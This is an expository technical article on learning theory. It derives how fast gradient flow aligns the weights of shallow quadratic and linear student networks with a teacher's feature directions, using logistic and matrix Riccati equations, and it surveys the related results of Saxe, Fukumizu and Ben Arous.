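# How fast gradient descent aligns the features of a shallow network, and what the proofs show about deep learning

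## What it means for a network to learn a feature

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm feeds examples to the network, compares its outputs with the desired ones, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Deep learning uses networks that stack many layers of such functions. The usual explanation for its success is that training finds, without human help, the aspects of the data that matter for the task. These aspects are called features, but the term has no universally accepted definition. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists a formal definition among the field's open problems, and *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) notes that research communities may use the word differently.

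Theorists have made the most progress with a narrow definition of a feature, as a direction in input space on which the desired output depends. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, for instance, Montanari and Wang (2026) study outputs that depend on the input only through its projections onto a few fixed directions. Feature learning then means finding the space that these directions span. This definition lets theorists ask how long training takes to align the weights with the features, provided the network is simple enough to analyse by hand. In the best-understood cases, the time grows only with the logarithm of the number of input coordinates.

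### A network with one hidden layer

A shallow network has one hidden layer of m neurons, where m is the network's width. The input x is a list of d numbers, and neuron j has a weight vector w_j, also a list of d numbers. The neuron computes the inner product w_j·x and applies a fixed function, called the activation, to the result. The network's output is the sum of the contributions from all m neurons.

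Two choices of activation make the training tractable. If the activation does nothing at all, the network is linear, and its output is UVᵀx, where the matrix V holds the hidden weights and U the output weights. A single matrix could compute the same function. Training is nonetheless a nonlinear process, because the error depends on products of entries of U and V. The other choice is to square:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_j [(w_j·x)² − |w_j|²].

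The subtracted term makes the output average to zero when the coordinates of x are independent standard Gaussians. If W is the d × m matrix with columns w_j, the output equals xᵀ(WWᵀ)x/√m minus a constant, so WWᵀ determines the network's output for every x.

Training minimises a loss, here the squared difference between the network's output and the desired output. Gradient descent repeatedly replaces the weights W with W − η∇L(W), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the step size. As η shrinks towards zero, the steps approach a smooth curve called gradient flow, which solves the differential equation dW/dt = −∇L(W). Theorists like gradient flow because they can sometimes solve this equation exactly when they can't solve the step-by-step recursion. They often simplify further by using the population loss, which is the average loss over the whole distribution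 of inputs, as if data were unlimited.

### Teacher and student

The desired outputs come from a second network with fixed weights, the teacher. The network in training is the student. Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, use the teacher

y = (1/Λ) Σ_j λ_j [(θ_j·x)² − 1], with Λ² = λ_1² + … + λ_r²,

where θ_1, …, θ_r are perpendicular directions of length one and λ_j > 0 is the strength of feature j. Requiring perpendicular directions costs no generality. A teacher with squared activations is a quadratic function of x, and the eigenvectors of its matrix supply perpendicular θ_j whatever weights the teacher had originally.

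The student receives only pairs of inputs and outputs. The researcher knows the teacher's features θ_j, having written the teacher, and can compare them with the student's weights at any point in training. This comparison is impossible for a network that classifies photographs, because the features are unknown.

For Gaussian inputs the problem simplifies further. If M is a symmetric matrix, the average of (xᵀMx − trace M)² is twice the sum of the squared entries of M. Applied to the difference between teacher and student, this makes the population loss proportional to the squared distance between the student's matrix, WWᵀ/√m, and the teacher's, Σ_j λ_j θ_jθ_jᵀ/Λ. Training the network therefore amounts to approximating one matrix by another of limited rank. Linear networks lead to the same kind of problem. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) assumes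 whitened inputs, whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and obtains a loss of ½‖UVᵀ − C‖² plus a constant, where C is the matrix of average products between outputs and inputs. The input-side singular vectors of C are the features, and its singular values are their strengths.

### Alignment

A student network can compute the same function as its teacher even if none of its neurons points along any of the teacher's features, so comparing each neuron with each feature is not a reliable way to measure progress. Suppose the teacher computes x_1² + x_2², so its features are the first two coordinate axes. A student with weight vectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 computes ½(x_1 + x_2)² + ½(x_1 − x_2)², which is the same function, yet each of its neurons is at 45 degrees to both axes.

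The same holds for any width. Multiplying W on the right by an orthogonal matrix O, which rotates the neurons among themselves, leaves WWᵀ unchanged, since (WO)(WO)ᵀ = WWᵀ. The data therefore do not determine a unique set of neurons. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting set of perfect students as a continuous family, and the random initial weights determine which one training reaches.

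A rotation cannot change the span of the weight vectors, the set of all directions formed by combining them. Ben Arous and colleagues therefore define the alignment a_j of the student with feature j as the squared length of the projection of θ_j onto that span. It is 0 if θ_j is perpendicular to every weight vector and 1 if θ_j is a combination of the weight vectors. In the example above, both alignments correctly equal 1.

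If all features have equal strength and the student has fewer neurons than the teacher, the teacher's rotational symmetry means that the student may settle on directions between the θ_j, so one has to compare the two spans as wholes. Alignment in this sense is informative only for networks narrower than their input, because if m is at least d, random weight vectors already span the entire input space and every alignment is 1 before training begins.

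It also ignores the lengths of the weight vectors, so it doesn't always improve when the loss falls. In the model that Bocchi and colleagues study, the lengths adjust first. Every neuron's squared length starts at 1, in their units, and settles near m/(m + 2). The loss falls during this phase, although the student has learned almost nothing about the teacher's directions. Conversely, weights can point the right way while they are still too small to affect the output.

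### Where training starts

Before training, the weights are random, and so is their span. Its average alignment with any fixed direction is m/d. This follows from considering d perpendicular unit vectors, one of which is the feature. The squared lengths of their projections onto an m-dimensional subspace always add up to m. A random subspace has no preferred direction, so each squared length is m/d on average. A student with 10 neurons and 10,000 input coordinates therefore starts with an alignment of about 0.001. For a single neuron, the alignment is about 1/d. Many papers instead report the cosine of the angle, whose size is about 1/√d.

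Martin, Bach and Biroli (2023), in *On the Impact of Overparameterization*, use a standard bound on how far the starting alignment of a network with m neurons falls from its average, m/d. The probability of a relative deviation larger than s is at most 2exp(−ms²/4). With 100 neurons, the probability that the starting alignment is more than 50 percent away from m/d is below half a percent. With one neuron, the bound gives no information about a deviation of that size, and the starting alignment depends heavily on chance.

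When the input dimension d is large, a student of moderate width m starts almost perpendicular to the teacher's directions. Bocchi and colleagues point out that, with squared activations, an exactly perpendicular start would leave the gradient with no component towards those directions, so the overlap would stay at zero. Training amplifies the small chance alignment of the random weights. This alignment grows at first in proportion to its own size, so its climb from 1/d takes a time of order log d. If m grows in proportion to d, the starting alignment does not vanish, and with m = d/2 it is one half in any dimension.

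### Width, and whether the weights move

A student is overparameterised if it has more neurons than the target needs (m > r). If m < r, the student cannot fit the teacher exactly, because the rank of WWᵀ is at most m. More commonly, "overparameterised" means that a network has more weights than there are training examples. Definitions also vary among papers on these same models. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) first defines the overparameterised regime as having more neurons than input coordinates, then extends it to a smaller width.

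Sufficient width does not guarantee that a network learns features. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) calls training lazy when the network behaves like its linear approximation around the initial weights, which hardly change. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment from that line of work. A student with 200 neurons imitates a teacher with three, on two-dimensional inputs, and a constant multiplies the student's output. When the constant is 0.1, the student's weights grow and gather around the teacher's directions, which is called rich training. When it is 30, the loss also falls, but the weights barely move. In lazy training, alignment stays near its starting value and the network needs more data. According to Ben Arous and colleagues, a lazy network needs about d² samples to learn a quadratic target, while a student that learns a few dominant features needs d times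 a power of log d.

### Three uses of "near-optimal"

Papers in this area often call a result optimal or nearly so, and they do not all refer to the same quantity.

In the simplest sense, a student network has learned feature j when the alignment a_j is at least 1 − ε for some small ε. A student with m neurons can learn all r features in this sense only if m is at least r, because its alignments with r perpendicular features add up to at most m. With 25 neurons and 100 features, the average alignment is at most one quarter.

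For narrow students, "optimal" therefore often means the best that the width permits. For features of equal strength, Martin and colleagues calculate that the overlap between the student's matrix WWᵀ and the teacher's, measured as the cosine between the two matrices, is at most √(m/r), or one half in the example just given. Their gradient flow reaches this value in the long run. When the strengths are unequal, the student does best by fitting the m strongest features and dropping the rest. The fraction of the initial loss that remains is then the sum of λ_j² over the dropped features, divided by the sum over all features. If λ_j = 1/j and the teacher is very wide, a student with ten neurons leaves about 6 percent of the loss, which is optimal for its width even though its alignment with the eleventh feature is close to zero.

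The remaining use is statistical and concerns the number of samples. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, prove that a two-layer network, trained one layer at a time, can learn a broad class of targets from about d samples. No method can improve on this dependence on d, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of d, but the constants can still be large. Montanari and Wang examine phase retrieval, the task of finding one direction from squared projections onto it. Suitable algorithms begin to succeed at d/2 samples, and below that number no algorithm beats a trivial guess. A single neuron that starts from random weights needs about 6d, twelve times as many. Success in that experiment means a cosine of at least one half, which is an alignment of at least 0.25, so a network can have a near-optimal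 sample count while its alignment is still far from 1.

### Three clocks

Statements about speed are just as easy to confuse, because they can refer to flow time, training steps or data points. Flow time t is the variable in the differential equation. For a small learning rate η, t is roughly ηk, where k is the number of training steps. The relation between k and the number of data points n depends on the algorithm. Full-batch gradient descent uses all n points at every step, so n can stay fixed while k grows. Online stochastic gradient descent (online SGD) uses one new point per step, so n and k are equal.

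The time needed to learn a feature can differ greatly between these measures of time. In the setting of Ben Arous and colleagues, a student learns a few dominant features in a flow time of order log d, and "logarithmic time" refers to this flow time. Random variation in single data points forces the learning rate of online SGD down to about 1/d, apart from logarithmic factors, so the number of steps, and with it the number of samples, is of order d times a power of log d. Going from a thousand input coordinates to a million doubles the flow time and multiplies the number of samples needed by more than a thousand.

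Flow time has no absolute unit, since multiplying the loss by ten makes the flow ten times as fast. Martin and colleagues report long convergence times, of order d, but they fix the total strength of the features and let r grow with d, so each feature has a strength of only 1/r. Bocchi and colleagues measure data in samples per input coordinate and write t = ηn/d, which moves a factor of d from the learning rate into the definition of time. Times from different papers can be compared only after adjusting for these conventions.

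### The claim and its conditions

The central claim is that if a target depends on a few directions of its input, gradient flow turns the span of a shallow student's weights until it contains those directions almost completely, in a flow time that grows like the logarithm of the input dimension d. Ben Arous and colleagues prove a version for squared activations in which the feature strengths λ_j fall off faster than 1/√j and the student has a fixed number m of neurons. For large d, the alignment with each of the m strongest features switches from nearly 0 to nearly 1 at a flow time proportional to (log d)/λ_j, so a feature half as strong takes twice as long.

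Every part of that statement depends on an assumption. Gaussian inputs make the loss a distance between matrices. Martin and colleagues note that independent coordinates are enough for this if their first four moments match the Gaussian ones, and linear networks need only whitened inputs. The target is known and has the same form as the student, so a perfect fit exists whenever m is at least r. The flow follows the population loss, which contains no sampling noise. The network has a single hidden layer, with an activation chosen because it makes the equations solvable. The restriction to "a few directions" matters because reaching a low loss takes a flow time closer to r log d when the strengths fall off more slowly and r grows with d.

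## The exact solution for one and two features

A teacher with one feature is simple enough to solve by hand. Its matrix is A = λθθᵀ, where θ has length one and λ is the feature's strength. Constant factors in the loss only set the units of time and of weight size. Without them, gradient flow minimises ¼‖WWᵀ − A‖², and the weights obey

dW/dt = (λθθᵀ − WWᵀ)W.

This is an Oja flow. According to *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, Erkki Oja introduced it in 1982 as a continuous-time model of principal component analysis, the statistical method that finds the directions in which data vary most. The first term adds a multiple of θ to each neuron's weight vector w_j, in proportion to the neuron's current overlap θ·w_j. The second term stops the weights from growing without limit.

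### Why the cubic term drops out

The second term, −WWᵀW, does not matter for the alignment, even though it is cubic in the weights and couples every neuron to every other. It can be written as −W(WᵀW), where WᵀW is an m × m matrix. Multiplying W on the right by such a matrix replaces each column of W with a combination of its existing columns. This can change the neurons' lengths and mix the neurons with one another, but it cannot take any of them out of their common span.

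To turn this into a proof, we can look for a solution of the form W(t) = exp(tA)W_0M(t), where W_0 holds the initial weights and M is an m × m matrix that starts as the identity. Differentiating the exponential gives AW, the flow's first term. The remaining term matches the second if dM/dt = −M(WᵀW). The determinant of M then shrinks at the finite relative rate trace(WᵀW), so it never reaches zero and M stays invertible. The columns of W(t) therefore always span the same space as the columns of exp(tA)W_0, which is the solution of the linear flow dW/dt = AW starting from W_0.

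For a single feature the exponential is

exp(tλθθᵀ) = I + (exp(λt) − 1)θθᵀ.

It stretches space along θ by the factor exp(λt) and leaves every perpendicular direction as it was.

### The logistic equation

What remains is plane geometry. Let a_0 be the starting alignment, and let v be the unit vector in the student's span that lies closest to θ. Then v = √a_0 θ + √(1 − a_0) n, where n is a unit vector perpendicular to θ. Every direction in the span that is perpendicular to v is also perpendicular to θ, so the stretch does not move it. The vector v becomes exp(λt)√a_0 θ + √(1 − a_0) n. The alignment at time t is the share of this vector's squared length that lies along θ:

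a(t) = a_0 exp(2λt) / [a_0 exp(2λt) + 1 − a_0].

In other words, the ratio a/(1 − a) grows by exactly the factor exp(2λt). Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

da/dt = 2λa(1 − a).

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population that grows exponentially until it runs out of room. The weights' size does not appear in it, and the width m enters only through the starting value a_0, which is about m/d. The time to reach an alignment of 1 − ε is

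(1/2λ)[log((1 − a_0)/a_0) + log((1 − ε)/ε)].

The first logarithm is the time to reach an alignment of one half, and the second is the time from there to the chosen accuracy. The times for λ = 1 and a_0 = m/d are as follows.

| Input coordinates d | Neurons m | Starting alignment | Time to 0.5 | Time to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.000001 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
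| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.0001 | 4.6 | 6.9 |

Going from 0.5 to 0.99 adds about 2.3 time units in every row, since this stretch depends only on λ and ε.

With a single neuron, the starting alignment varies widely from run to run, but the time to align depends on its logarithm, which reduces the effect. In about 8 percent of runs, the neuron starts with less than a hundredth of the typical alignment 1/d. Starting at one hundredth adds 2.3 time units. The neuron fails to align only if it starts exactly perpendicular to θ, which has probability zero with random weights.

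### Where the logarithm comes from

The logistic equation has two fixed points. At a = 1, the weights contain the feature, and small disturbances die out. At a = 0, the weights are perpendicular to the feature, and small disturbances grow at the rate 2λ, so the point is unstable. In high dimension, random weights start very close to a = 0, and the alignment grows exponentially from there, which is why the waiting time depends on the logarithm of d.

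The power method, a standard algorithm for finding the leading eigenvector of a matrix, works the same way. It repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the matrix and rescales the result. With the matrix I + ηλθθᵀ, each multiplication enlarges the component along θ by a factor of 1 + ηλ and leaves the other components unchanged. After about (log d)/(2ηλ) multiplications, half of the vector's squared length lies along θ. In flow time, this is again (log d)/(2λ). A student with m neurons corresponds to the block version of the method, which multiplies m vectors at once and tracks their span.

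The comparison also shows that extra width speeds up alignment only slightly. More neurons give the student a larger starting overlap but don't change the growth rate, so log d becomes log(d/m) in the alignment time. At λ = 1, a hundred times as many neurons shorten that time by 2.3 units.

Fast alignment also doesn't guarantee that the loss falls equally fast. A student with m neurons and one feature to learn has m − 1 surplus directions. Once θ lies in the span, the squared size z of the weights along such a direction obeys dz/dt = −2z², so it decays only like 1/(2t), while the alignment approaches 1 exponentially. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* notes that earlier work found this kind of power-law convergence in overparameterised students.

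### Two features

With two perpendicular features θ_1 and θ_2, of strengths λ_1 > λ_2 > 0, the alignments a_1 and a_2 alone no longer determine how they evolve. Their evolution also depends on c, the inner product of the two features' projections onto the student's span, which can be nonzero even though the features are perpendicular. Let P be the projection onto that span, and define the 2 × 2 matrix G by G_ij = θ_iᵀPθ_j. Its diagonal entries are a_1 and a_2, and its off-diagonal entry is c.

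The span again moves as under exp(tA), now with A = λ_1θ_1θ_1ᵀ + λ_2θ_2θ_2ᵀ. In a short time the linear flow shifts every vector in the span by a small multiple of A times that vector, and only the part of the shift that points out of the span turns it. This gives

dP/dt = (I − P)AP + PA(I − P) = AP + PA − 2PAP.

Multiplying by the features on both sides gives the equation for G,

dG/dt = ΛG + GΛ − 2GΛG,

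where Λ now stands for the diagonal matrix with entries λ_1 and λ_2, and no longer for the single normalising number in the teacher's formula. An equation of this type, quadratic in an unknown matrix, is a matrix Riccati equation. Ben Arous and colleagues derive it for any number of features. They keep the constant factors of the loss, which multiply the right-hand side by a fixed number and so change the units of time but not the shape of any curve.

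Written out entry by entry, the equation becomes

da_1/dt = 2λ_1a_1(1 − a_1) − 2λ_2c²,

da_2/dt = 2λ_2a_2(1 − a_2) − 2λ_1c²,

dc/dt = c[λ_1(1 − 2a_1) + λ_2(1 − 2a_2)].

The terms ΛG + GΛ make a_1, a_2 and c grow exponentially at the start, at the rates 2λ_1, 2λ_2 and λ_1 + λ_2 respectively. The term −2GΛG makes the growth saturate, and it cancels the other two terms when G is the identity, which means that the span contains both features. It also produces the terms in c², which make each alignment slow the other.

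If c is zero at the start, it stays zero, and the system splits into two separate logistic equations. Each feature then aligns independently and reaches half alignment at time about log(d/m)/(2λ_j). With random initial weights, c is small but not zero. For strengths 2 and 1, it first grows at rate 3. When the strong feature has aligned and the weak one has not, c shrinks at rate 1, and once both have aligned, it shrinks at rate 3.

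### Competition between the features

Suppose the student's span contains one direction that has components along both features, θ_1 and θ_2. As training turns this direction towards θ_1, it loses its component along θ_2. The student must then recover θ_2 from the rest of its span.

Only the weaker feature can become less aligned in this way. The projection of θ_1 onto the span has squared length a_1, and its component along θ_1 is also a_1. That leaves a squared length of a_1 − a_1² for all other directions, including θ_2, so c² is at most a_1(1 − a_1). Inserting this bound into the first equation gives da_1/dt ≥ 2(λ_1 − λ_2)a_1(1 − a_1), which is never negative. The same argument for the weaker feature gives a negative lower bound, so a_2 may fall.

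Ben Arous and colleagues plot an example with feature strengths 2 and 1, two neurons, 1,024 input coordinates and random initial weights. The alignment with the weaker feature rises and falls before it settles, even though training follows the exact gradient of the population loss, without noise.

A change of variable shows how common such dips are. If G is invertible, which for random weights means at least two neurons, then G⁻¹ − I obeys a linear equation, and its solution is

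G(t)⁻¹ − I = exp(−tΛ)[G(0)⁻¹ − I]exp(−tΛ).

This is the matrix counterpart of the rule that a/(1 − a) grows by a factor of exp(2λt). Let r be the squared cosine of the angle between the two projected features at the start. For strengths 2 and 1 in high dimension, the formula implies that a_2 dips at some point exactly when r is greater than 8/9, meaning the projections are within about 19 degrees of being parallel or opposite. With two neurons, which span a random plane, this happens in about 22 percent of starts. With ten neurons, it happens in fewer than one start in 10,000, because two random directions in a ten-dimensional space are rarely that close to parallel or opposite.

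Suppose both alignments start at 2/1,024 and the two projections are 13 degrees apart. The stronger feature reaches half alignment at time 1.6 or so, just as it would alone. The weaker feature's alignment climbs to 0.023 by then, falls back to 0.018 at about 2.25, and rises again. It reaches one half at about 4.6, whereas a feature of strength 1 without a competitor would get there at 3.1.

Once the stronger feature has been learned, the weaker one lags by (1/2λ_2) log(1/(1 − r)), which gives the delay of 1.5 time units in this example. For two neurons with random weights, the average lag is (log 2)/λ_2, or about 0.7 time units at λ_2 = 1, regardless of d. Competition can therefore distort a learning curve and delay a weak feature, but it does not change the logarithmic dependence on dimension.

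The formula for G⁻¹ also shows that a student that starts with a larger matrix G(0) than another keeps the larger matrix throughout training, even while one of its own alignments is falling. Here "larger" means that the difference of the two matrices has no negative eigenvalue. The larger matrix has the smaller inverse, and multiplying the inverses by exp(−tΛ) on the left and right preserves their order. Ben Arous and colleagues illustrate this by multiplying their starting matrix by 1.25 and following both solutions, and they base their theorems for many features on the same property.

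A student with a single neuron behaves differently because its weights span only one direction. The components of the weight vector along the two features grow like exp(λ_1t) and exp(λ_2t), so the ratio a_1/a_2 grows like exp(2(λ_1 − λ_2)t). The alignment with the weaker feature rises at first and then returns to zero. If the strengths are nearly equal, the stronger feature takes a long time to dominate. With strengths 1 and 0.9 and equal starting overlaps, the ratio takes 23 time units to reach 99 to 1, more than three times as long as the climb to half alignment from a random start in a million dimensions. *High-Dimensional Analysis* proves a general version for target matrices with distinct, non-zero eigenvalues. If the student has no more neurons than the target has positive eigenvalues, the final approach is exponential, at a rate equal to the smaller of 2λ_m and λ_m − λ_(m+1). Convergence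 is therefore slow when λ_m and λ_(m+1) are nearly equal, whatever the input dimension.

### An older S-shaped curve, for size

The logistic equation appeared earlier in the theory of neural networks, but for a different quantity. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied linear networks with whitened inputs. They decomposed the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs into modes. Each mode pairs an input direction with an output direction, and its singular value s measures how strongly the two are related. In the terms used here, the input directions are the features, and each feature's strength is its s.

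From arbitrary initial weights the modes compete, much as the two features above do, and Saxe and colleagues found the resulting equations difficult to solve exactly. They therefore chose special initial weights. Each input direction feeds its own pattern of hidden neurons, the same pattern feeds the matching output direction, and the patterns of different modes are perpendicular. Under gradient flow this arrangement persists, so the modes never interact, and two numbers describe each of them: the size p of the weights from the input direction into the hidden layer, and the size q of the weights from there to the output direction. They obey

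τ dp/dt = q(s − pq), τ dq/dt = p(s − pq),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The network has learned the mode when the product u = pq equals s. By the product rule, τ du/dt = (p² + q²)(s − u). If p and q start equal they remain equal, so p² + q² = 2u and

du/dt = 2u(s − u)/τ.

The strength u follows an S-shaped curve. It stays near zero for a long time, rises quickly and levels off at s. The time from a small value u_0 to within u_0 of s is (τ/s) log(s/u_0). Saxe and colleagues summarise this as a learning time of order τ/s, with a weak logarithmic dependence on the cutoff u_0. Learning takes less time when s is larger, so a network learns strong relations between input and output before weak ones.

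Dividing u by s turns this into the alignment equation, with s/τ in place of λ. The two curves are identical, but they describe different processes. In the solution of Saxe and colleagues, every direction is correct from the start, so the alignment is always 1, and u measures how large the weights along that direction have become. The logarithm contains the initial size u_0, which the experimenter chooses, rather than the data's dimension d. With s = 1 and u_0 = 10⁻⁶, a mode reaches half its final strength after 6.9τ, regardless of the number of input coordinates. This matches the table's entry for a million input coordinates by coincidence.

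A quadratic student with one neuron shows how the two processes fit together. Its squared length n = |w|² obeys

dn/dt = 2n(λa − n).

While the alignment a is tiny, the feature contributes almost nothing to the growth of the weights. Once a reaches 1, the equation becomes dn/dt = 2n(λ − n), the equation of Saxe and colleagues. Alignment affects the growth in size without being affected by size, a one-way dependence that is special to the model with a single trained layer.

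Saxe and colleagues also simulated linear networks starting from small random weights, which do not satisfy their special condition, and found that the curves from their formula were still a good approximation. The formula does not explain why, because it does not model weights turning towards the right directions. Explaining this requires a solution that starts from unaligned weights.

### Balanced initial weights

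Kenji Fukumizu had already found an exact solution for the gradient flow of a linear network with one hidden layer in 1998. His solution doesn't require the initial weights to point in any particular direction, but it does require a different condition, which theorists call balance.

The need for balance comes from having two trained layers. For a linear network UVᵀ with whitened inputs, gradient flow is

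dU/dt = (C − UVᵀ)V, dV/dt = (C − UVᵀ)ᵀU,

where C is the matrix of average products between outputs and inputs. Differentiating UᵀU and VᵀV gives the same expression twice, so the difference B = UᵀU − VᵀV never changes during training. The initial weights are balanced if B = 0. Stack U on top of V to form a single matrix W. Balanced weights then satisfy

dW/dt = AW − ½WWᵀW,

where A now has C in its upper right block, Cᵀ in its lower left block, and zeros elsewhere. Apart from the factor ½, which rescaling the weights removes, this is the Oja flow again. The positive eigenvalues of A are the singular values of C.

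If B is not zero, the equation for U gains the term +½UB and the equation for V gains −½VB. Because the signs differ, the extra terms no longer multiply the stacked matrix on the right by a single matrix, so the argument that they only mix its columns fails. The exception is when B is a multiple of the identity. The extra terms then multiply U by one number and V by its negative, and A can absorb them on its diagonal. The quadratic student trains only the matrix W and has no second layer to balance, so its exact solution holds for any initial weights.

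In all these cases the solution has the same form. For dW/dt = (A − WWᵀ)W it is

WWᵀ(t) = exp(tA)W_0 [I + 2W_0ᵀ(∫_0^t exp(2sA)ds)W_0]⁻¹ W_0ᵀexp(tA).

The outer factors determine the span, as in the derivation above, and the inverse in the middle limits the size. *High-Dimensional Analysis* traces this formula to work by Wei-Yong Yan, Uwe Helmke and John Moore in 1994. In their study of linear networks, Martin and colleagues credit Fukumizu with applying it to balanced weights. The two credits are compatible, because Yan, Helmke and Moore analysed Oja's flow in its own right, and Fukumizu showed that the training of a network follows such a flow.

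Oja's original flow has a slightly different second term, −WWᵀAW, which also multiplies W on the right by an m × m matrix. The column span of W therefore moves the same way, and if A is positive definite, replacing W by A^½W turns one flow into the other. *Global Convergence of Oja's Component Flow for General Square Matrices* (2025) shows that in Oja's version WWᵀ obeys a Riccati equation, the weights never lose rank, and the columns become orthonormal exponentially fast even when A is not symmetric.

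The solutions of Fukumizu and of Saxe and colleagues overlap, but neither contains the other. Both cover aligned weights with p = q. Aligned weights with p ≠ q violate the balance condition, so Fukumizu's solution excludes them, while Saxe and colleagues solve that case separately in their supplement. Only Fukumizu's solution covers balanced weights that point in arbitrary directions.

### Relaxing the special weights

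Balance is a restriction because the usual random initial weights do not automatically satisfy it, as *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) points out. In *From Lazy to Rich*, Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) weaken the condition to B = βI for any number β. (They write λ for this number, but here λ denotes the strength of a feature.) The weights in one layer may then be much larger than those in the other. They prove that a common random initialisation approaches this form as the network becomes infinitely wide. They still assume whitened inputs, and they fix the number of hidden neurons at the smaller of the input and output dimensions.

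The imbalance β turns out to decide what kind of learning takes place. For a single aligned mode the reason takes one line. Since q² − p² = β, the sum p² + q² equals √(β² + 4u²), and the equation for the strength of the mode becomes

τ du/dt = √(β² + 4u²)(s − u).

With β = 0, this is the S-shaped curve of Saxe and colleagues, and the network learns strong modes first. With |β| much larger than s, the square root is nearly constant, and u approaches s exponentially at the rate |β|/τ. This rate doesn't depend on s, so the network learns all modes at the same speed, which is typical of lazy training. Dominé and colleagues prove both limits. In the large-|β| limit, the layer with large weights hardly adapts to the task, while the layer with small weights still takes on the task's structure. The regime depends on the size of |β| relative to s, rather than on the ratio between the layers' weights.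 If the squared weights in both layers are far smaller than s, then |β| is too, and the curve keeps its S shape even when one layer's weights are much larger than the other's.

*Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network* (Xu and Ziyin, 2024) drops the condition on the weights. It solves a linear network with one output, any number of hidden neurons and any initial weights, but requires all inputs to lie on a single line through the origin. The hidden weights then change only along that line. Xu and Ziyin also use "alignment" in another sense, for the cosine between the weights of the two layers, which in their model either rises throughout training or falls throughout. Because the inputs lie on one line, the data determine the only relevant direction before training begins. The solution therefore describes how the two layers adjust to each other, but not how a network finds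 a feature among d possible directions, which is the step that takes a time of order log d.

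## Many features at once: how time depends on dimension and width

With r features, the alignment matrix G has r(r + 1)/2 different entries, and each can affect the others. If r grows with the input dimension d, the small delays that two competing features cause each other might add up to a long one. Earlier proofs left this open. According to Ben Arous and colleagues, some assumed that all features have the same strength, while another allowed unequal strengths but bounded the computing time by d raised to a power proportional to λ_1/λ_r. If λ_j = 1/j, that ratio equals r, so the bound is too large to be useful even for a hundred features. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that, to leading order, each feature aligns as if it were alone, so the delays do not add up.

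### Feature strengths that follow a power law

In their setting, the strengths are λ_j = j^−α for some α ≥ 0, and r grows like d^β with β between 0 and 1. All features are equally strong when α = 0, and the tenth feature is a tenth as strong as the first when α = 1.

How wide the student must be depends on whether α is above or below ½. The loss weights each feature by its squared strength, and the sum of the squares, Σ j^−2α, stays bounded as r grows only if α is above ½. In that case a few strong features account for most of the loss, so a student with a fixed number m of neurons can do well however many features the teacher has. If α is below ½, any fixed number of features accounts for a vanishing share of the loss as r grows, so the student's width has to grow in proportion to r.

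Let S be the square root of the sum of squared strengths, and define the unit of time

T = √m · S · log(d/m).

Theorem 1 of Ben Arous and colleagues states that, as d grows, the alignment with feature j at flow time sT tends to 0 if s < 1/λ_j and to 1 if s > 1/λ_j. This threshold is the single-feature waiting time, log(d/m)/(2λ_j), expressed on a slower time scale. The factors √m and S appear because the student's output is a sum divided by √m and the teacher's is a sum divided by S.

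For α above ½, S and m stay bounded, so the student learns any fixed feature in a time of order log d. For α below ½, S grows like r^(½−α) and √m like r^½, so T is of order r^(1−α) log d. The weakest features that matter have 1/λ_j of order r^α, and multiplying this by T gives a total time of order r log d.

In the logarithmic case, the student is narrower than the teacher, because its number of neurons is fixed while the number of features grows without limit. Fast alignment therefore doesn't require overparameterisation. A student with ten neurons learns the ten strongest features about as quickly as a wider student would, but its final loss is higher.

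The switch from 0 to 1 is sharp only in the limit, and it is more gradual in real networks. With a million input coordinates and ten neurons, the logistic curve takes 38 percent as long to climb from 0.1 to 0.9 as it takes to reach one half from the start. This fraction shrinks only like 1/log d.

The theorem has two further weaknesses at realistic sizes. For α above ½, the probability that it fails shrinks as the student gets wider, but not as d grows, so the guarantee is weak for a student with two or three neurons. For α below ½, it covers the strongest m(1 − (log d)^(−1/8)) features, or all r if that number is smaller. The term (log d)^(−1/8) tends to zero so slowly that it is still 0.72 at d = 1,000,000. At that dimension, the guarantee covers only about 28 percent of the features for a student as wide as its teacher. This low coverage is probably due more to the method of proof than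 to how the network behaves.

### Trapping the coupled matrix between two decoupled ones

The proof uses two properties of the Riccati equation that already held for two features. A larger starting matrix stays larger, and a diagonal one stays diagonal, so its entries follow separate logistic curves. Ben Arous and colleagues therefore look for one diagonal matrix larger than the true G(0) and one smaller. The true G(t) must stay between the solutions that start from these two matrices, so its diagonal entries, which are the alignments, must stay between theirs.

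In the earlier example with strengths 2 and 1, both alignments start at 2/1,024. The two projected features are 13 degrees apart, so the off-diagonal entry c of G(0) is 97 percent as large as the diagonal ones. Adding |c| to both diagonal entries and setting the off-diagonal entry to zero gives a matrix larger than G(0). Subtracting |c| instead gives a smaller one. The alignment with the weak feature reaches one half at time 2.8 when the system starts from the larger matrix, and at time 5.0 when it starts from the smaller one. The true alignment dips on the way and reaches one half at time 4.6.

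The gap of 2.2 time units depends on the angle between the projections and hardly at all on d, while the waiting time grows with log d. If time is measured in units of log d, the gap therefore shrinks to zero as d grows, and both bounds converge to the same step function. The true alignment lies between the bounds, so it converges to that function too, even if it rises and falls on the way. With many features, the main difficulty is finding diagonal bounds that are close enough for the whole random matrix G(0) at once. An adapted version of this bounding argument also covers online SGD.

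### How sharp steps add up to a smooth loss curve

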